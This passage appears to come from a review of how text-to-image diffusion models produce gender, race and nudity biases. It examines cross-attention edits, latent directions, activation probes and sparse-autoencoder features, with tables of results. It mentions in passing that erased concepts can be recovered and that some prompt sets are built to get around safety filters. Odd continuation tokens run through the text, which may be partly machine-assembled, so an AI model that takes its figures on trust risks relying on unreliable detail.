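They generated test images, had CLIP label them, and adjusted $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ until the split was close to even. Over 35 professions, the average deviation from an even split fell from 0.67 to 0.22, which is roughly a change from an 84–16 split to a 61–39 split. On the I2P prompts, an edit meant to reduce nudity cut the number of nude images by 49%.

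This doesn't show that either problem originates in cross-attention, even though the edit changed only that part. The edited layer responds to "doctor" roughly as the old one would if the text encoder had produced a different vector, $c_{\text{doctor}}+\alpha_1 c_{\text{male}}+\alpha_2 c_{\text{female}}$, so the result would look the same whether the skew began in the encoder or in the cross-attention matrices. As with Text Embedding Steering, a correction tuned to balance the images could also have offset a skew from elsewhere in the network.

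The same difficulty arises with nudity. Gandikota and colleagues compared their cross-attention edit with ESD-u, which retrains the network's other layers and leaves cross-attention unchanged. ESD-u cut nudity by 64%, more than the edit did. If changing either part reduces nudity, a reduction from changing one of them doesn't show that the cause lies there.

The correction also depends on wording. When Park and colleagues tested the edit with simple prompts, the deviation fell from 0.71 to 0.34, but with prompts that also described a setting it fell only to 0.49. Gandikota and colleagues themselves found that 50% of Stable Diffusion's images of "a person" showed men, compared with 88% for "a successful person". Editing "doctor" does not correct the bias associated with "successful". The edit also left BiasMap's overlap score almost unchanged, at 0.352, although it reduced the gap between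 men and women to 25 points.

*Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods For Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2023) reports that people can often recover concepts that such edits remove. This implies that the edits mostly cut the link between a word and a concept, while the ability to draw it remains in other weights. Later versions are more selective. LocoEdit, which *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) uses for comparison, changes only the cross-attention layers most responsible for a concept. *Empty SPACE* (2026) produces matrices in which many entries are zero. Neither compares cross-attention with the rest of the network.

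### Why broad features come first

The denoising network fixes large features before small ones because noise hides small ones more easily. Training weakens a clean image $x_0$ and adds noise $\epsilon$ to it:

$$z_t=s_t\,x_0+\sqrt{1-s_t^2}\;\epsilon$$

The signal strength $s_t$ falls toward zero as the noise increases. When $s_t$ is 0.2, the image keeps a fifth of its original strength and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.98. Suppose a figure differs from its background by 1 in the clean grid, and so by 0.2 in the noisy one. The noise hides this difference in any single cell. But a figure might fill 400 cells, about a tenth of a 64-by-64 grid, and averaging over them divides the noise by 20, to about 0.05, so the figure stands out. An earring that covers four cells stays hidden, because averaging over four cells only reduces the noise to 0.49.

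At this noise level, the network can learn to predict where a person stands, but its best prediction of an earring is a blur of many possibilities. Generation runs through the same levels from high noise to low, so posture and outline form first. By the time small details appear, little noise is left, and the network can hardly change the outline. Hair length, shoulders and the cut of clothing cover many cells, which is probably why perceived gender shows up early. *Attention of a Kiss* (2025) describes a similar order in the attention maps of a video generator, where the composition looks settled from the earliest steps.

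### Switching the prompt partway

*Strike a POSE* (Chakraborty, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) tested when gender and layout become hard to change. The researchers used four generators and prompts covering 20 occupations, such as "A realistic photograph of a woman working as a chef". For each image of a woman, they generated one of a man from the same starting noise.

Changing the gender word in the prompt affected much more than the person's apparent gender. Men were more often shown doing the job, while women more often posed or looked at the camera. Women also looked younger than men in 79 of the 80 combinations of occupation and generator. *Stable Diffusion Exposed* (2023) had already found that changing only the gender word alters the whole image, including areas without people.

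To see when these differences form, the team decoded the network's estimate of the finished image at every step. In a second test, they guided the early steps with the prompt for one gender and the remaining steps with the prompt for the other. This test is an intervention because they changed the early steps and then measured how much of the effect survived.

| | Stable Diffusion 2.0 | Stable Diffusion 3.5 | FLUX.1 | PixArt-Σ |
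|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layout difference reaches 80% of its final size after | 12% of steps | 11% | 11% | 25% |
| Requested gender is recognizable in 90% of estimates after | 26% of steps | 21% | 11% | 35% |
| Team switches the prompt after | 40% of steps | 36% | 21% | 40% |
| Final layout inherited from the first prompt | 81% | 77% | 81% | 57% |
| Final images that show the second gender | 71% | 81% | 50% | 100% |

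Layout was hard to reverse in the first three models. Gender was easier to reverse, but how easily depended on the model. In FLUX.1, half the images did not show the second gender, even though its prompt guided 79% of the steps. In PixArt-Σ, the first gender was usually recognizable before the prompt switch, yet every image changed to the second. A gender visible in a half-finished image can therefore still change.

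These prompts named a gender, so the test doesn't directly show when a model picks one for itself. One of the comparison methods comes closer by starting with a neutral prompt, such as one for "a person working as a chef", and naming the gender only after the switch. With this method, the share of images showing the requested gender fell by 9 to 11 percentage points in all four generators. In about one image in ten, the default gender that had begun to form persisted despite an explicit request for another. It would probably persist more often without such a request.

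The team's own method uses the average of the model's predictions for a man and a woman during the early steps, then switches to the prediction for the requested gender. This removed 79–97% of the gap between men and women in features such as posture, gaze and activity, and the requested gender still appeared in at least 95% of images. The early steps can therefore determine an image's layout before the person's gender is fixed.

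The remaining gaps fit the order from broad to fine: 27–40% of the gaps in early-forming features were left, compared with 73–82% of those in late-forming features. Smiles, for example, still differed between men and women, and women wore jewelry slightly more often than before. The study has no comparable timing for race, because its measurement of skin tone worked on only 5–9% of faces.

### When the prompt leaves gender open

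In *Attention, May I Have Your Decision?*, Zaleska, Popek and colleagues (2026) studied how Stable Diffusion 1.5 determines a person's appearance when the prompt doesn't specify it. They generated images from neutral prompts such as "a photo of a person" and used a classifier to label the finished images. For each layer and denoising step, they then trained a linear classifier, called a probe, to predict the label from the network's activations.

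The probes were more accurate after self-attention layers, where image positions draw on one another, than after cross-attention layers, where they draw on the prompt's words. Zaleska and colleagues propose that the starting noise contains scattered hints, perhaps of long hair in one place and lipstick in another, and that self-attention combines them into a consistent person.

They tested this by pushing the activations toward a randomly chosen gender, along the direction each probe had found. They did this in the same blocks of the network, after either self-attention or cross-attention. The scores measure the distance from an even mix, and a gender score of 0.564 corresponds to a 90–10 split.

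| | Unchanged | After cross-attention | After self-attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.564 | 0.365 | 0.085 |
| Age | 0.752 | 0.612 | 0.273 |
| Race | 0.558 | 0.428 | 0.298 |

The study is strong evidence against treating cross-attention maps as showing the model's choice of gender. A method that looks only at cross-attention misses the layers where men and women in otherwise neutral runs are easiest to tell apart and to change. The steering result is still a form of control, though, because it depends on how strongly the team pushed in each place, and the balance between men and women again comes from choosing the gender at random.

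The team also argues that cross-attention plays no part in the choice of gender when the prompt contains no gender word, but that doesn't follow. All the runs for a prompt use the same keys and values, so any bias toward men in the text vectors affects every run. A probe can only learn from differences between runs, so it would miss this bias. The starting noise may determine which images show women, while the text vectors help determine whether women appear in 10% of images or 50%. Experiments on a single prompt can explain which images show women without explaining that proportion.

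The probes also don't show when the network settles how a person looks. The team began steering at step 15, when the probes had become clearly better than chance, but the choice could exist earlier in a form that a linear probe can't read. If the sampler adds no fresh noise, the starting grid and the prompt determine the outcome before the first step.

Rahman, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Fairness Auditing Across Guidance Scales in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, show that a half-finished image can be a poor guide to how masculine the person will look in the final one. They decoded the images at each of 50 steps in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and used CLIP to score how masculine the person looked. With 35 steps left, they picked pairs of runs whose scores differed by less than 0.005. On a scale from 0 to 1, the final scores of some pairs differed by almost 1. CLIP scored images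 that still contained noise, so it may have missed signs of gender that the network was already using. *Strike a POSE* instead decoded the network's estimate of the clean image, which may be why gender seemed to settle earlier in that study.

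## Directions in the network's activations that stand for gender, race or nudity

A half-finished picture may not show a gender that the denoising network is already using, so some researchers study the network's activations directly. They look for latent directions, which are vectors that make an attribute such as a smile, a gender or nudity appear or disappear when added to the activations. Many of these vectors work well, but one that can turn a male doctor into a female one isn't necessarily the reason the model makes most doctors male.

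### Attributes as vectors in the bottleneck

The idea goes back to Kwon, Jeong and Uh (2022), in *Diffusion Models already have a Semantic Latent Space*. They found that adding a vector at the bottleneck of a U-Net changes the image in a way people can name, such as putting a smile on a face, and they called the bottleneck's activations h-space. In the notation of *Unsupervised Discovery of Interpretable Directions in h-space of Pre-trained Diffusion Models* (2023), the edit replaces the activation $h_t$ at step $t$ with

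$$\hat{h}_t=h_t+\Delta h_t^{\text{attr}}$$

The same vector has much the same effect on different images and at different denoising steps. A longer vector changes the image more, usually while leaving the picture intact. Kwon and colleagues showed this for models that generate faces, dogs, churches or bedrooms without a prompt. They ran the network twice per step, once with the vector and once without. *Discovering Interpretable Directions in the Semantic Latent Space of Diffusion Models* (2023) found that one run per step with a rescaled vector gives very similar edits.

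Finding a vector for a particular concept was harder. One method in that paper finds the vectors that change the network's noise prediction the most. For a small vector $\delta$, the change is approximately $J\delta$, where $J$ is a matrix that describes how the prediction responds to each activation, and the method finds the $\delta$ of fixed length that makes $J\delta$ largest. This calculation doesn't refer to gender or nudity, so someone has to look at the edited images afterwards to work out what each vector does, and the concept they wanted may not be among the results.

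Other methods start from a chosen attribute but need external models and data. Kwon and colleagues' original method relied on CLIP and paired descriptions of the image before and after the edit. Supervised searches need a separate classifier, trained on labelled images, for each concept.

### Learning a vector for a chosen concept

The method of Li and colleagues uses only the image generator itself. To find a vector for "female", it works as follows:

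1. Stable Diffusion 1.4 generates 1,000 images from a prompt that names the concept, such as "a photo of a female face".
2. The researchers freeze the model and shorten the prompt to "a photo of a face".
3. They add noise to one of the images and a trainable vector $c$ to the bottleneck, and the network predicts the noise.
4. They adjust $c$ to reduce the error, leave everything else unchanged, and repeat this for 10,000 steps.

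The loss is the ordinary training loss with one more input:

$$c^*=\arg\min_c\ \mathbb{E}\left[\left\lVert \epsilon-\epsilon_\theta\big(z_t^{+},\,t,\,\tau(y^-),\,c\big)\right\rVert^2\right]$$

Here $z_t^{+}$ is the noisy latent of a female face and $\tau(y^-)$ is the encoded prompt "a photo of a face". With that prompt and a very noisy image, the network's best prediction is a mixture of male and female faces. All the images show women, so this prediction is wrong in the same way every time. The weights and the prompt are fixed, so only $c$ can correct the error.

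The vector has 81,920 numbers, one for each activation in the bottleneck. All 1,000 images share this vector at every denoising step, so it can't store them individually and can learn only what they have in common that the prompt leaves out.

A vector learned to represent gender can also encode other features of the images. When Li and colleagues learned vectors from CelebA's photographs of celebrities, the vectors also encoded the centred position of the faces. Stable Diffusion draws women in different poses and layouts from men, so a "female" vector probably includes some of those differences too.

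### A vector for "not sexual"

Nudity has no single opposite that a prompt could name, since the alternatives include every kind of clothing. Li and colleagues therefore used a negative prompt, which steers generation away from what the text describes. They generated images of "a gorgeous person" with "sexual" as the negative prompt, then trained a vector to help the frozen model reconstruct those images from "a gorgeous person" alone. The vector therefore had to reproduce the negative prompt's effect.

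They also tried the more obvious method of learning a "sexual" vector and subtracting it. They tested both methods on the 931 sexual prompts in I2P, a collection of user prompts that often lead to unsafe images. Without a vector, 37% of images were flagged, compared with 30% when the "sexual" vector was subtracted and 22% with the "anti-sexual" vector.

Subtracting the vector for nudity worked less well than adding the opposite vector, which suggests that no single direction runs from clothed to naked. Li and colleagues suggest that subtraction moves the activations outside the range on which the vector was trained. The added vector may also work partly by adding clothes instead of cancelling a signal for nudity. If so, we can learn little from its success about what produced the nudity.

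### Results for occupations and unsafe prompts

To make generated images fairer, the team learned vectors from images of "a woman", "a man" and three racial groups, then added one at random to the network's activations for each new image. They tested 36 occupations with 150 images each and used CLIP to label the people. In the table, 0 means an even mix and 1 means that only one group appears. The comparison method is Unified Concept Editing, which changes the cross-attention weights.

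| Test | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Unified Concept Editing | Bottleneck vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.68 | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| Gender, with "successful" in the prompt | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.23 |
| Race | 0.56 | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| Race, with "successful" in the prompt | 0.48 | 0.35 | 0.20 |

The vectors learned from "a person" worked for occupations not used in training, and adding "successful" to the prompt made little difference. The race scores are less certain than the gender scores because CLIP makes more mistakes with race. *EquiSteer* (Gaintseva, Achara and colleagues, 2026) compared CLIP with GPT-4o on newer models' images and found that they agreed on gender at least 98% of the time. But in SDXL's images, CLIP labelled as White only 26% of the people whom GPT-4o labelled White.

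The averages also hide some failures. Images of doctors went from 96% one gender to an even split, but images of construction workers went only from 100% to 90%, and those of nurses from 100% to 81%. If every nurse generated with the female vector was a woman, 62% of those generated with the male vector must have been women too.

*EquiSteer* also reports results for these vectors on eight occupations in Stable Diffusion 1.5. Doctors were again evenly split, but only 0.4% of nurses were men. The share of men among teachers fell from 22% to 8%. This means that at most 16% of the teachers who received the male vector were men, fewer than with no vector. Teachers were almost evenly split in the original test, which used a different model version and different prompts, so the balance may depend on such details.

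To make images safer, Li and colleagues added an "anti-sexual" and an "anti-violence" vector together and generated five images for each I2P prompt. They also combined the vectors with two existing methods: Safe Latent Diffusion, which steers images away from a written list of harms, and ESD, which retrains the network.

| Base method | All I2P prompts, without → with vectors | Sexual prompts, without → with vectors |
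|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 41% → 27% | 38% → 22% |
| Safe Latent Diffusion | 20% → 16% | 15% → 9% |
| ESD | 32% → 27% | 18% → 13% |

Safe Latent Diffusion alone left fewer flagged images than the vectors alone, but combining the two worked better than either. Adding vectors for other harms, such as hate, removed more unsafe content but made the images match their prompts less closely.

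The vectors transfer between subjects. One learned from running dogs also made cats and people run, which is good evidence that the bottleneck represents some attributes in a similar way for different subjects. The vectors can also be added together. Combining the gender and age vectors gave a gender score of 0.12, compared with 0.17 for the gender vector alone, so the age vector didn't disturb the gender balance.

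### Reading the bottleneck with ordinary prompts

Training a vector for each concept takes time. In *Decoding Diffusion*, Zeng, Chen and Wong (2024) avoided this by running the model on written descriptions and recording its bottleneck activations. To isolate the effect of the words, they compared only runs with the same starting noise and averaged the differences over many samples of noise. They also used a variant of the model that predicts the finished image in a single step, because the ordinary model's activations varied too much from step to step.

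Zeng and colleagues took descriptions of men and women in ten occupations, removed the words that gave the gender, and measured how far the bottleneck activations moved. For most jobs, removing the gender from a description of a woman moved them further than removing it from a description of a man, so the neutral version was closer to the male one. The difference was 0.047 for pilots and almost zero for teachers. Without gender words, women appeared in 1.67% of the images of pilots and 58% of the images of teachers. Across the ten jobs, the share of women tended to be lower where the difference was larger (the correlation is about −0.86).

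The method works for other subjects as well. The team grouped the activations for thousands of food captions and could read the meaning of each group from its captions. Adding the average activation of the "square plate" group to a run with the prompt "a photo of food" produced a square plate. Also adding the average for the "pot" group produced a square pot.

The occupation result is a correlation that we should expect wherever the bias begins. If a prompt for a pilot produces a man, the activations that helped draw him will probably resemble those from a prompt for a male pilot. A biased text vector would have this effect because the text enters the U-Net at layers that come before the bottleneck. A bias that the image layers learned from the training pictures would have the same effect.

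### Does the vector explain the male default?

Li and colleagues conclude that inappropriate images can be attributed to concepts in the model's internal space. Their experiments show that adding a vector controls the image, which is weaker evidence. A simplified example shows the difference. Suppose the model draws a man whenever

$$u+v+n+p>0$$

where $u$ is the lean toward men along the gender direction in the bottleneck and $v$ is the lean from everything else. The number $n$ comes from the starting noise and follows a standard bell curve, and $p$ is the push from an added vector.

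If $u+v=1.75$ and there is no push, 96% of doctors are men, as in Stable Diffusion 1.4. A random push of +4 or −4 brings the share of men to about 51%. For a given push, the result depends only on the sum of $u$ and $v$, so it would be the same whether the bottleneck direction supplied all of the lean or none of it. Removing the direction would distinguish these two cases, because setting $u$ to zero would produce an even split if the lean was all in $u$ and change nothing if it was all in $v$.

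The example also shows how the method can fail for nurses. If $u+v=-4.3$, the same random push makes 19% of nurses men, as in the original test, because it is too weak to overcome the lean toward women.

To show that a direction causes the male default, researchers would need three findings:

- The direction is active when the prompt doesn't mention gender.
- Its strength during a run predicts the gender of the person in that image.
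- Removing it brings the mix close to even, while removing a random direction doesn't.

Li and colleagues showed none of these, because they tested the effect of adding their vectors and didn't measure or remove the same directions in ordinary runs. Zeng and colleagues provide some evidence for the first two, but their measure predicts the average for an occupation, not the gender in each image. Zaleska and colleagues come closer on individual images, with probes that predicted a person's gender from the activations behind neutral prompts and were most accurate around the middle of the network. But the probes learned their own directions, which may differ from those of Li and colleagues.

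Zaleska and colleagues also tested whether the activations differ between prompts that specify a gender and prompts that don't. They trained probes to tell from the activations whether a man was drawn for "a photo of a person" or "a photo of a man", and did the same for women. The probes were right 62% of the time for men and 71% for women, where guessing would give 50%. The activations therefore differ, although some of the difference may reflect the extra information in the prompt. This matters because Li and colleagues learned their vectors from images whose prompts named the gender. Zaleska and colleagues found that directions learned from either kind of prompt balanced gender about equally well, with scores of 0.089 and 0.087. We therefore can't tell from successful steering which direction the model uses when the prompt doesn't specify a gender.

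*EquiSteer* comes closest to testing removal. It works on the output of the cross-attention layers, first removing the part of the activations that lies along the male and female directions, then adding one of the two directions at random. On eight occupations in Stable Diffusion 1.5, adding alone left the share of each gender an average of 16.5 percentage points from an even split. Removing the existing signal first reduced this to 9.5 points. For nurses, the distance fell from 39 points to 15. The existing signal seems to work against the correction, as we would expect if it contributed to the skew. But Gaintseva and colleagues don't report what happens when they remove the signal and add nothing, so the balance could still come from the random choice of gender.

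Another of their measurements suggests this signal may be weak at the start. In the first denoising step, the response along the male direction was much lower for "a doctor" than for "a male doctor", and the gap was clear enough to identify nearly all prompts that named a gender. The low response doesn't rule out the direction as a cause of the skew, because a small, steady lean could still produce a large one.

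Removing a gender direction from the U-Net's bottleneck would also require care. If activations along the direction average 5 for men and 3 for women, setting them to zero would push every image past the female average. Setting them to 4, the midpoint, would be a fairer test. If the gender skew remained after removal, the same information might have bypassed the bottleneck through the U-Net's skip connections. Even a reduction in the skew would show only that it passes through the bottleneck, since it could still begin in the text encoder.

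### Directions in diffusion transformers

Many current generators are diffusion transformers, which have no bottleneck to search. *Fully Unsupervised Self-debiasing of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) proposed using the activations of the image tokens instead, but only in principle. *ELROND* (2026) then found directions for "person" in the text vectors that guide FLUX Schnell, including some that change demographic attributes. As with the early bottleneck searches, some of the directions it finds have no visible effect or produce meaningless textures.

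*Few Channels Draw The Whole Picture* (2026) reports that in FLUX models, a few channels with unusually large activations carry much of a prompt's meaning. Copying these channels' activations from one run to another transfers attributes between the images. The channels might also represent gender, but this method tests content specified in the prompt, not what the model adds by default.

*FairFlow* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) looked for gender and race in the activations of FLUX.1-dev and Stable Diffusion 3. The researchers ran two prompts with the same starting noise, such as one for a male doctor and one for a female doctor. They then copied one layer's image activations from the second run into the first during the early steps, and measured how similar the result looked to the second image. Similarity was highest for a few layers, including layers 2, 18, 26 and 54 of FLUX.1-dev.

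Copying activity between runs is stronger evidence than adding a learned vector, because the activity comes from the model's own processing. However, both prompts named a gender, so the test shows which layers carry out that instruction but not which layers lead the model to generate a man when the prompt names no gender. The similarity score also covers the whole image, so a layer could score highly because copying its activity reproduced the pose or background.

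Chen and colleagues next learned gender and race vectors for the selected layers and tested them on 100 occupations, adding the vectors only in the early steps. They scored the results from 0, where only one group appears, to 1, an even mix. For FLUX.1-dev, the gender score rose from 0.084 to 0.600, equivalent to going from a 96–4 split to 70–30. The table shows several versions of the method in Stable Diffusion 3.

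| Vectors added | Gender | Race |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.113 | 0.176 |
| Plain difference between the two runs | 0.090 | 0.183 |
| Learned, in randomly chosen layers | 0.430 | 0.506 |
| Learned, in the selected layers | 0.597 | 0.656 |

Steering the random layers achieved about two-thirds of the improvement, so steering can work well even outside the layers that the copying test singled out. The plain difference (second row) describes how the model's activity changes when the prompt names another gender, but adding it barely affected the mix. A learned vector can be any addition to the activations that changes the output, whether or not the model normally uses it. The plain difference may also have been too weak or too noisy, so this result is a reason for caution about learned vectors rather than proof that they are artificial.

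The study also found that in Stable Diffusion 3, the text activations for a neutral occupation prompt soon became more similar to those for the stereotyped version than to those for the opposite one. When the team steered only the image activations, the text activations moved back. Chen and colleagues see this as a loop in which text and image reinforce the bias. Their experiment shows that changing the image activations changes the text activations, but not that the change in the text then makes the image more stereotyped. Holding the text activations fixed and counting the people again would test that.

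SANA, another diffusion transformer, keeps separate cross-attention layers, so *EquiSteer* could apply the same method to it as to Stable Diffusion. The average distance from an even gender split fell from 47 percentage points to 10. The reduction was smaller for prompts describing several people, because the method makes one decision for the whole image.

FLUX's text activations also have a direction for nudity, which can be subtracted to reduce nudity in the images. *SHIFT* (Konovalova, Idrisov and Alanov, 2026) computed it by averaging the difference in activations between 135 pairs of prompts with and without nudity, then subtracted it during generation. On the I2P prompts, the number of exposed body parts that NudeNet detected in FLUX Schnell's images fell from 612 to 105. A direction computed at the first denoising step worked at all later steps, and directions computed in Schnell,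 the fast version, also worked in the full model, FLUX.1-dev.

This result doesn't show that the nudity originates in the transformer, because Konovalova and colleagues changed the activations that carry the prompt, so the image side received a weaker request. They also altered the summary vector from CLIP before it entered the transformer. A single direction also may not capture everything about nudity. In *Steering Fields* (2026), a correction that adapts to the activations suppressed nudity better than fixed directions at every layer and strength tested. Both methods used the same 50 pairs of nudity-related prompts.

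## Sparse features that drive biased output

A vector like the one Li and colleagues learned for "female" changes thousands of activations at once, so it doesn't show which of them represent hair, face shape or clothing. Examining single neurons doesn't help much, because many neurons respond to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore use sparse autoencoders to split a diffusion model's activations into features, hoping that each feature has one meaning and that some of them produce the bias.

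### Why single neurons are hard to read

A network can represent more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neuron values. Suppose a layer has two neurons and stores long hair as (1, 0), glasses as (−0.5, 0.87) and a uniform as (−0.5, −0.87). A value of −0.5 on the first neuron could then mean glasses or a uniform. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic.

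A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained on the activations of a frozen model. Its encoder turns a vector of activations $h$ into a much longer list of feature strengths $s$ and keeps only the $k$ largest. Its decoder then rebuilds the activations from those few features:

$$s=\text{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(h-b)\big),\qquad \hat h=W_{\text{dec}}\,s+b$$

Training minimizes the reconstruction loss $\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2$ and uses no labels. Because only $k$ features can be active at a time, the autoencoder reconstructs best when each one represents something that recurs across many images. Someone then has to infer what each feature means from the images that activate it most strongly.

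Suppose the autoencoder in the two-neuron example has one feature per concept, with $k=1$ and $b=0$. Long hair at strength 2 gives the activations (2, 0). The encoder scores long hair at 2 and the other two concepts at −1. It keeps only the highest score, and the decoder returns (2, 0). If the person also wears glasses at strength 1, the activations are (1.5, 0.87), and the scores are 1.5 for long hair, 0 for glasses and −1.5 for a uniform. The decoder now returns (1.5, 0), which loses the glasses and gives a loss of about 0.76. Concepts overlap less in real layers, which have hundreds or thousands of neurons, but autoencoders still lose some information.

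### How DiffLens finds bias features

Shi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Dissecting and Mitigating Diffusion Bias via Mechanistic Interpretability*, used a sparse autoencoder to look for features behind gender, age and racial bias. They tested their method, DiffLens, on Stable Diffusion and on P2, a model that generates celebrity faces without a prompt. It has four steps:

1. Train an autoencoder on bottleneck activations from generated images. It has 4,096 features for P2 and 5,120 for Stable Diffusion, and keeps 32 at a time.
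2. Train a linear classifier to read perceived gender, age or race from the same activations.
3. Calculate how much each feature contributes to the classifier's answer over 1,000 images, and select the 30 features that contribute most.
4. Multiply the selected features by a chosen factor while the model generates new images.

For the third step, the team sums gradients along a path from a baseline $s'$, such as all zeros, to the actual feature strengths $s$:

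$$S_i=(s_i-s'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial F\big(s'+\alpha(s-s')\big)}{\partial s_i}\,d\alpha$$

$F$ is the classifier's probability for a label such as "male". When the gradient is summed over the whole path, the scores of all features add up to the total change in $F$. The gradient at the end of the path alone would be misleading, because $F$ hardly responds to further changes once it has reached 99%.

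In an invented example, an image has short hair at strength 2, a moustache at strength 1 and a smile at strength 3. The classifier gives these features weights of 0.8, 1.5 and 0, so they contribute 1.6, 1.5 and 0 to its total. This raises the probability of "male" from 50% to 96%. The method assigns 24 points of the 46-point increase to short hair, 22 to the moustache and none to the smile.

This calculation involves the classifier but not the rest of the image generator, so it finds features that reveal gender, whether or not they affect the picture. The fourth step tests for that effect by adding only the change in the selected features, $W_{\text{dec}}(s_{\text{new}}-s)$, to the original activations, so anything the autoencoder failed to reconstruct stays in place.

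### How well scaling the features works

To balance the images, Shi and colleagues chose a group at random with equal probability and strengthened its features by a factor of 1.4 to 1.5 for gender, 3 for old people and 5 for Black people. They used Stable Diffusion to generate 500 images each of doctors, firefighters, nurses and receptionists. In the table, 0 means an even mix, and a lower FID means better images.

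| Method | Gender | Age | Race | FID after balancing gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.564 | 0.752 | 0.558 | 120 |
| Vectors, method of Kwon and colleagues | 0.408 | 0.682 | 0.524 | 166 |
| H-Distribution (guidance at the bottleneck) | 0.222 | 0.506 | 0.544 | 152 |
| Vectors, method of Li and colleagues | 0.305 | 0.052 | 0.175 | 129 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.050 | 0.746 | 0.198 | 161 |
| DiffLens | 0.046 | 0.049 | 0.401 | 113 |

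For gender, DiffLens moved the average split from about 90–10 to 53–47, with no loss of image quality by this measure. It improved the balance much less for race, where the single vectors of Li and colleagues worked better. Shi and colleagues suggest that uneven data and the difficulty of labelling race may explain the weaker result.

The gender split on P2 went from 66–34 to almost exactly even. But a single vector learned with the method of Kwon and colleagues did nearly as well, so balancing the output doesn't require sparse features. The benefit of sparse features is clearer in a comparison of ways to choose what to change in P2. In that comparison, similarity means how closely the edited image matches the original, with 1 for a perfect match.

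| What the team changed | How they chose it | Gender split | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | Strongest activity | 63–37 | 0.806 |
| Sparse features | Strongest activity | 71–29 | 0.939 |
| Neurons | Attribution | 55–45 | 0.860 |
| Sparse features | Attribution | 50–50 | 0.948 |

Using sparse features kept more of the original image, and choosing features by attribution brought the gender split closer to even. Choosing the most active sparse features made the split worse than before, presumably because the strongest features in a portrait often have little to do with gender. Ten features chosen by attribution balanced the images about as well as 30.

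Unlike adding a vector, scaling also gives some evidence about which features were already active. A feature at zero stays at zero when multiplied by 1.5, so features for the chosen gender must already have been partly active in at least some images that would otherwise have shown the other gender. We would expect this if these features contribute to the default. The even split, however, comes from choosing the group at random.

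### Hair, moustaches and turned heads

Shi and colleagues also changed features one at a time. One gave people short hair and another gave them a moustache, and both affected perceived gender. A feature for a side pose counted toward both gender and age because it often appeared in images of older men. The team could change gender separately from the side pose, short hair or a smile.

Perceived gender therefore seems to depend on several features that researchers can change separately. But the side pose also shows how much the classifier determines what counts as a bias feature. A turned head helps the classifier predict gender if men turn their heads more often in its training images, even though the pose itself isn't a sign of gender. If the poses in those images had been balanced, the side pose might not have counted as a bias feature, even with the same image generator.

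For Stable Diffusion, the classifier's training images came from prompts that named all three attributes, such as "a male old Indian person". The selected features, like the vectors of Li and colleagues, may therefore reflect how the model follows such instructions more than what it generates when the prompt doesn't specify these attributes.

Shi and colleagues argue that the features are distinct because their vectors are nearly at right angles to one another, with an average cosine similarity of 0.04. This is weak evidence, because random vectors with hundreds of entries are also nearly at right angles. A feature could also have several meanings even if its vector were at right angles to all the others. The team acknowledges that the features may not fully match human concepts.

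### Copying features between images

The best causal evidence for sparse features comes from SDXL Turbo, a version of SDXL that needs only one to four denoising steps. In *One-Step is Enough*, Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024) trained autoencoders on the changes that four of its blocks make to the image, using activations from 1.5 million prompts. They then ran 296 pairs of prompts that differed in one respect, such as a pig instead of a bunny, starting each pair from the same noise. In the pig's run, they removed some of the features active where the pig was and inserted features from the bunny.

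For eight of nine kinds of edit, sparse features brought the picture closer to the new prompt than neurons or whole activations did, for the same amount of overall change. The exception was object deletion, where the object sometimes moved elsewhere in the picture instead of disappearing. As in *FairFlow*, the team took what it inserted from the model's own runs. The features also worked in the ordinary version of SDXL without retraining.

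The edits changed things like objects, poses, colours and styles, and the benchmark has no category for gender or race. Features at the bottleneck, where DiffLens works, had little effect in SDXL Turbo. The most useful features were in two later blocks, one mainly for objects and details and the other for colour, background and style. This suggests that a search limited to the bottleneck could miss important features, but it doesn't contradict DiffLens, which used other models.

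### Sparse features in text vectors

Text encoders can be split up in the same way. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Gender Bias Control for Text-to-Image Generation via Sparse Autoencoder*, introduced SAE Debias, which works on CLIP's text vectors. They trained an autoencoder on about 257,000 short biographies of people in 28 occupations. For each occupation $P$, they subtracted the average feature strengths for women from those for men, then moved the text vector $z$ along the result:

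$$\Delta^{(P)}=\mu_{\text{male}}^{(P)}-\mu_{\text{female}}^{(P)},\qquad z'=z+W_{\text{dec}}\big(\gamma\,\Delta^{(P)}\big)$$

where $\gamma$ is a small negative number. For an occupation not in the biographies, they used a weighted mix of the stored differences.

They tested the method on 83 occupations with ten images each and measured skew as the average share of the majority gender. Even a balanced model would score about 62%, because ten random draws usually don't split evenly.

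| Model | Skew before | Skew after |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 85.2% | 83.5% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 83.3% | 81.9% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 83.0% | 82.5% |
| SDXL | 94.0% | 88.0% |

With so few images per occupation, the changes in the first three models could be due to chance. The change in SDXL is too large to be explained that way, but its Inception Score, a measure of image quality and variety, fell from 13.8 to 10.3.

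The effect may be small partly because $\gamma$ is negative for every occupation, so SAE Debias always pushes toward women, which is the wrong direction for nurses. The method also makes little use of separate features. Its decoder is linear, so decoding the difference between the averages for men and women gives the difference between their average reconstructed text vectors. SAE Debias therefore uses one direction per occupation, much as a method without an autoencoder would.

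### Features for nudity and other unsafe content

In *Concept Steerers*, Kim and Ghadiyaram (2025) applied a sparse autoencoder to text vectors to suppress nudity. They encoded a list of words such as "naked" and "topless", decoded the active features, and subtracted the result from the vectors of the user's prompt. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, the nudity rate on the I2P prompts fell from 17.8% to 0.36%.

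An ordinary negative prompt reduced it to 0.74%, so the autoencoder added little on these prompts. The autoencoder made a much larger difference on four sets of prompts designed to get around safety measures, where it cut the average rate from 87% to 4%, while the negative prompt cut it to 27%. The experiment doesn't isolate a feature for nudity, because the team subtracted every feature that the word list activated. They also trained the autoencoder on the I2P prompts used in the test, which may have improved its results on those prompts.

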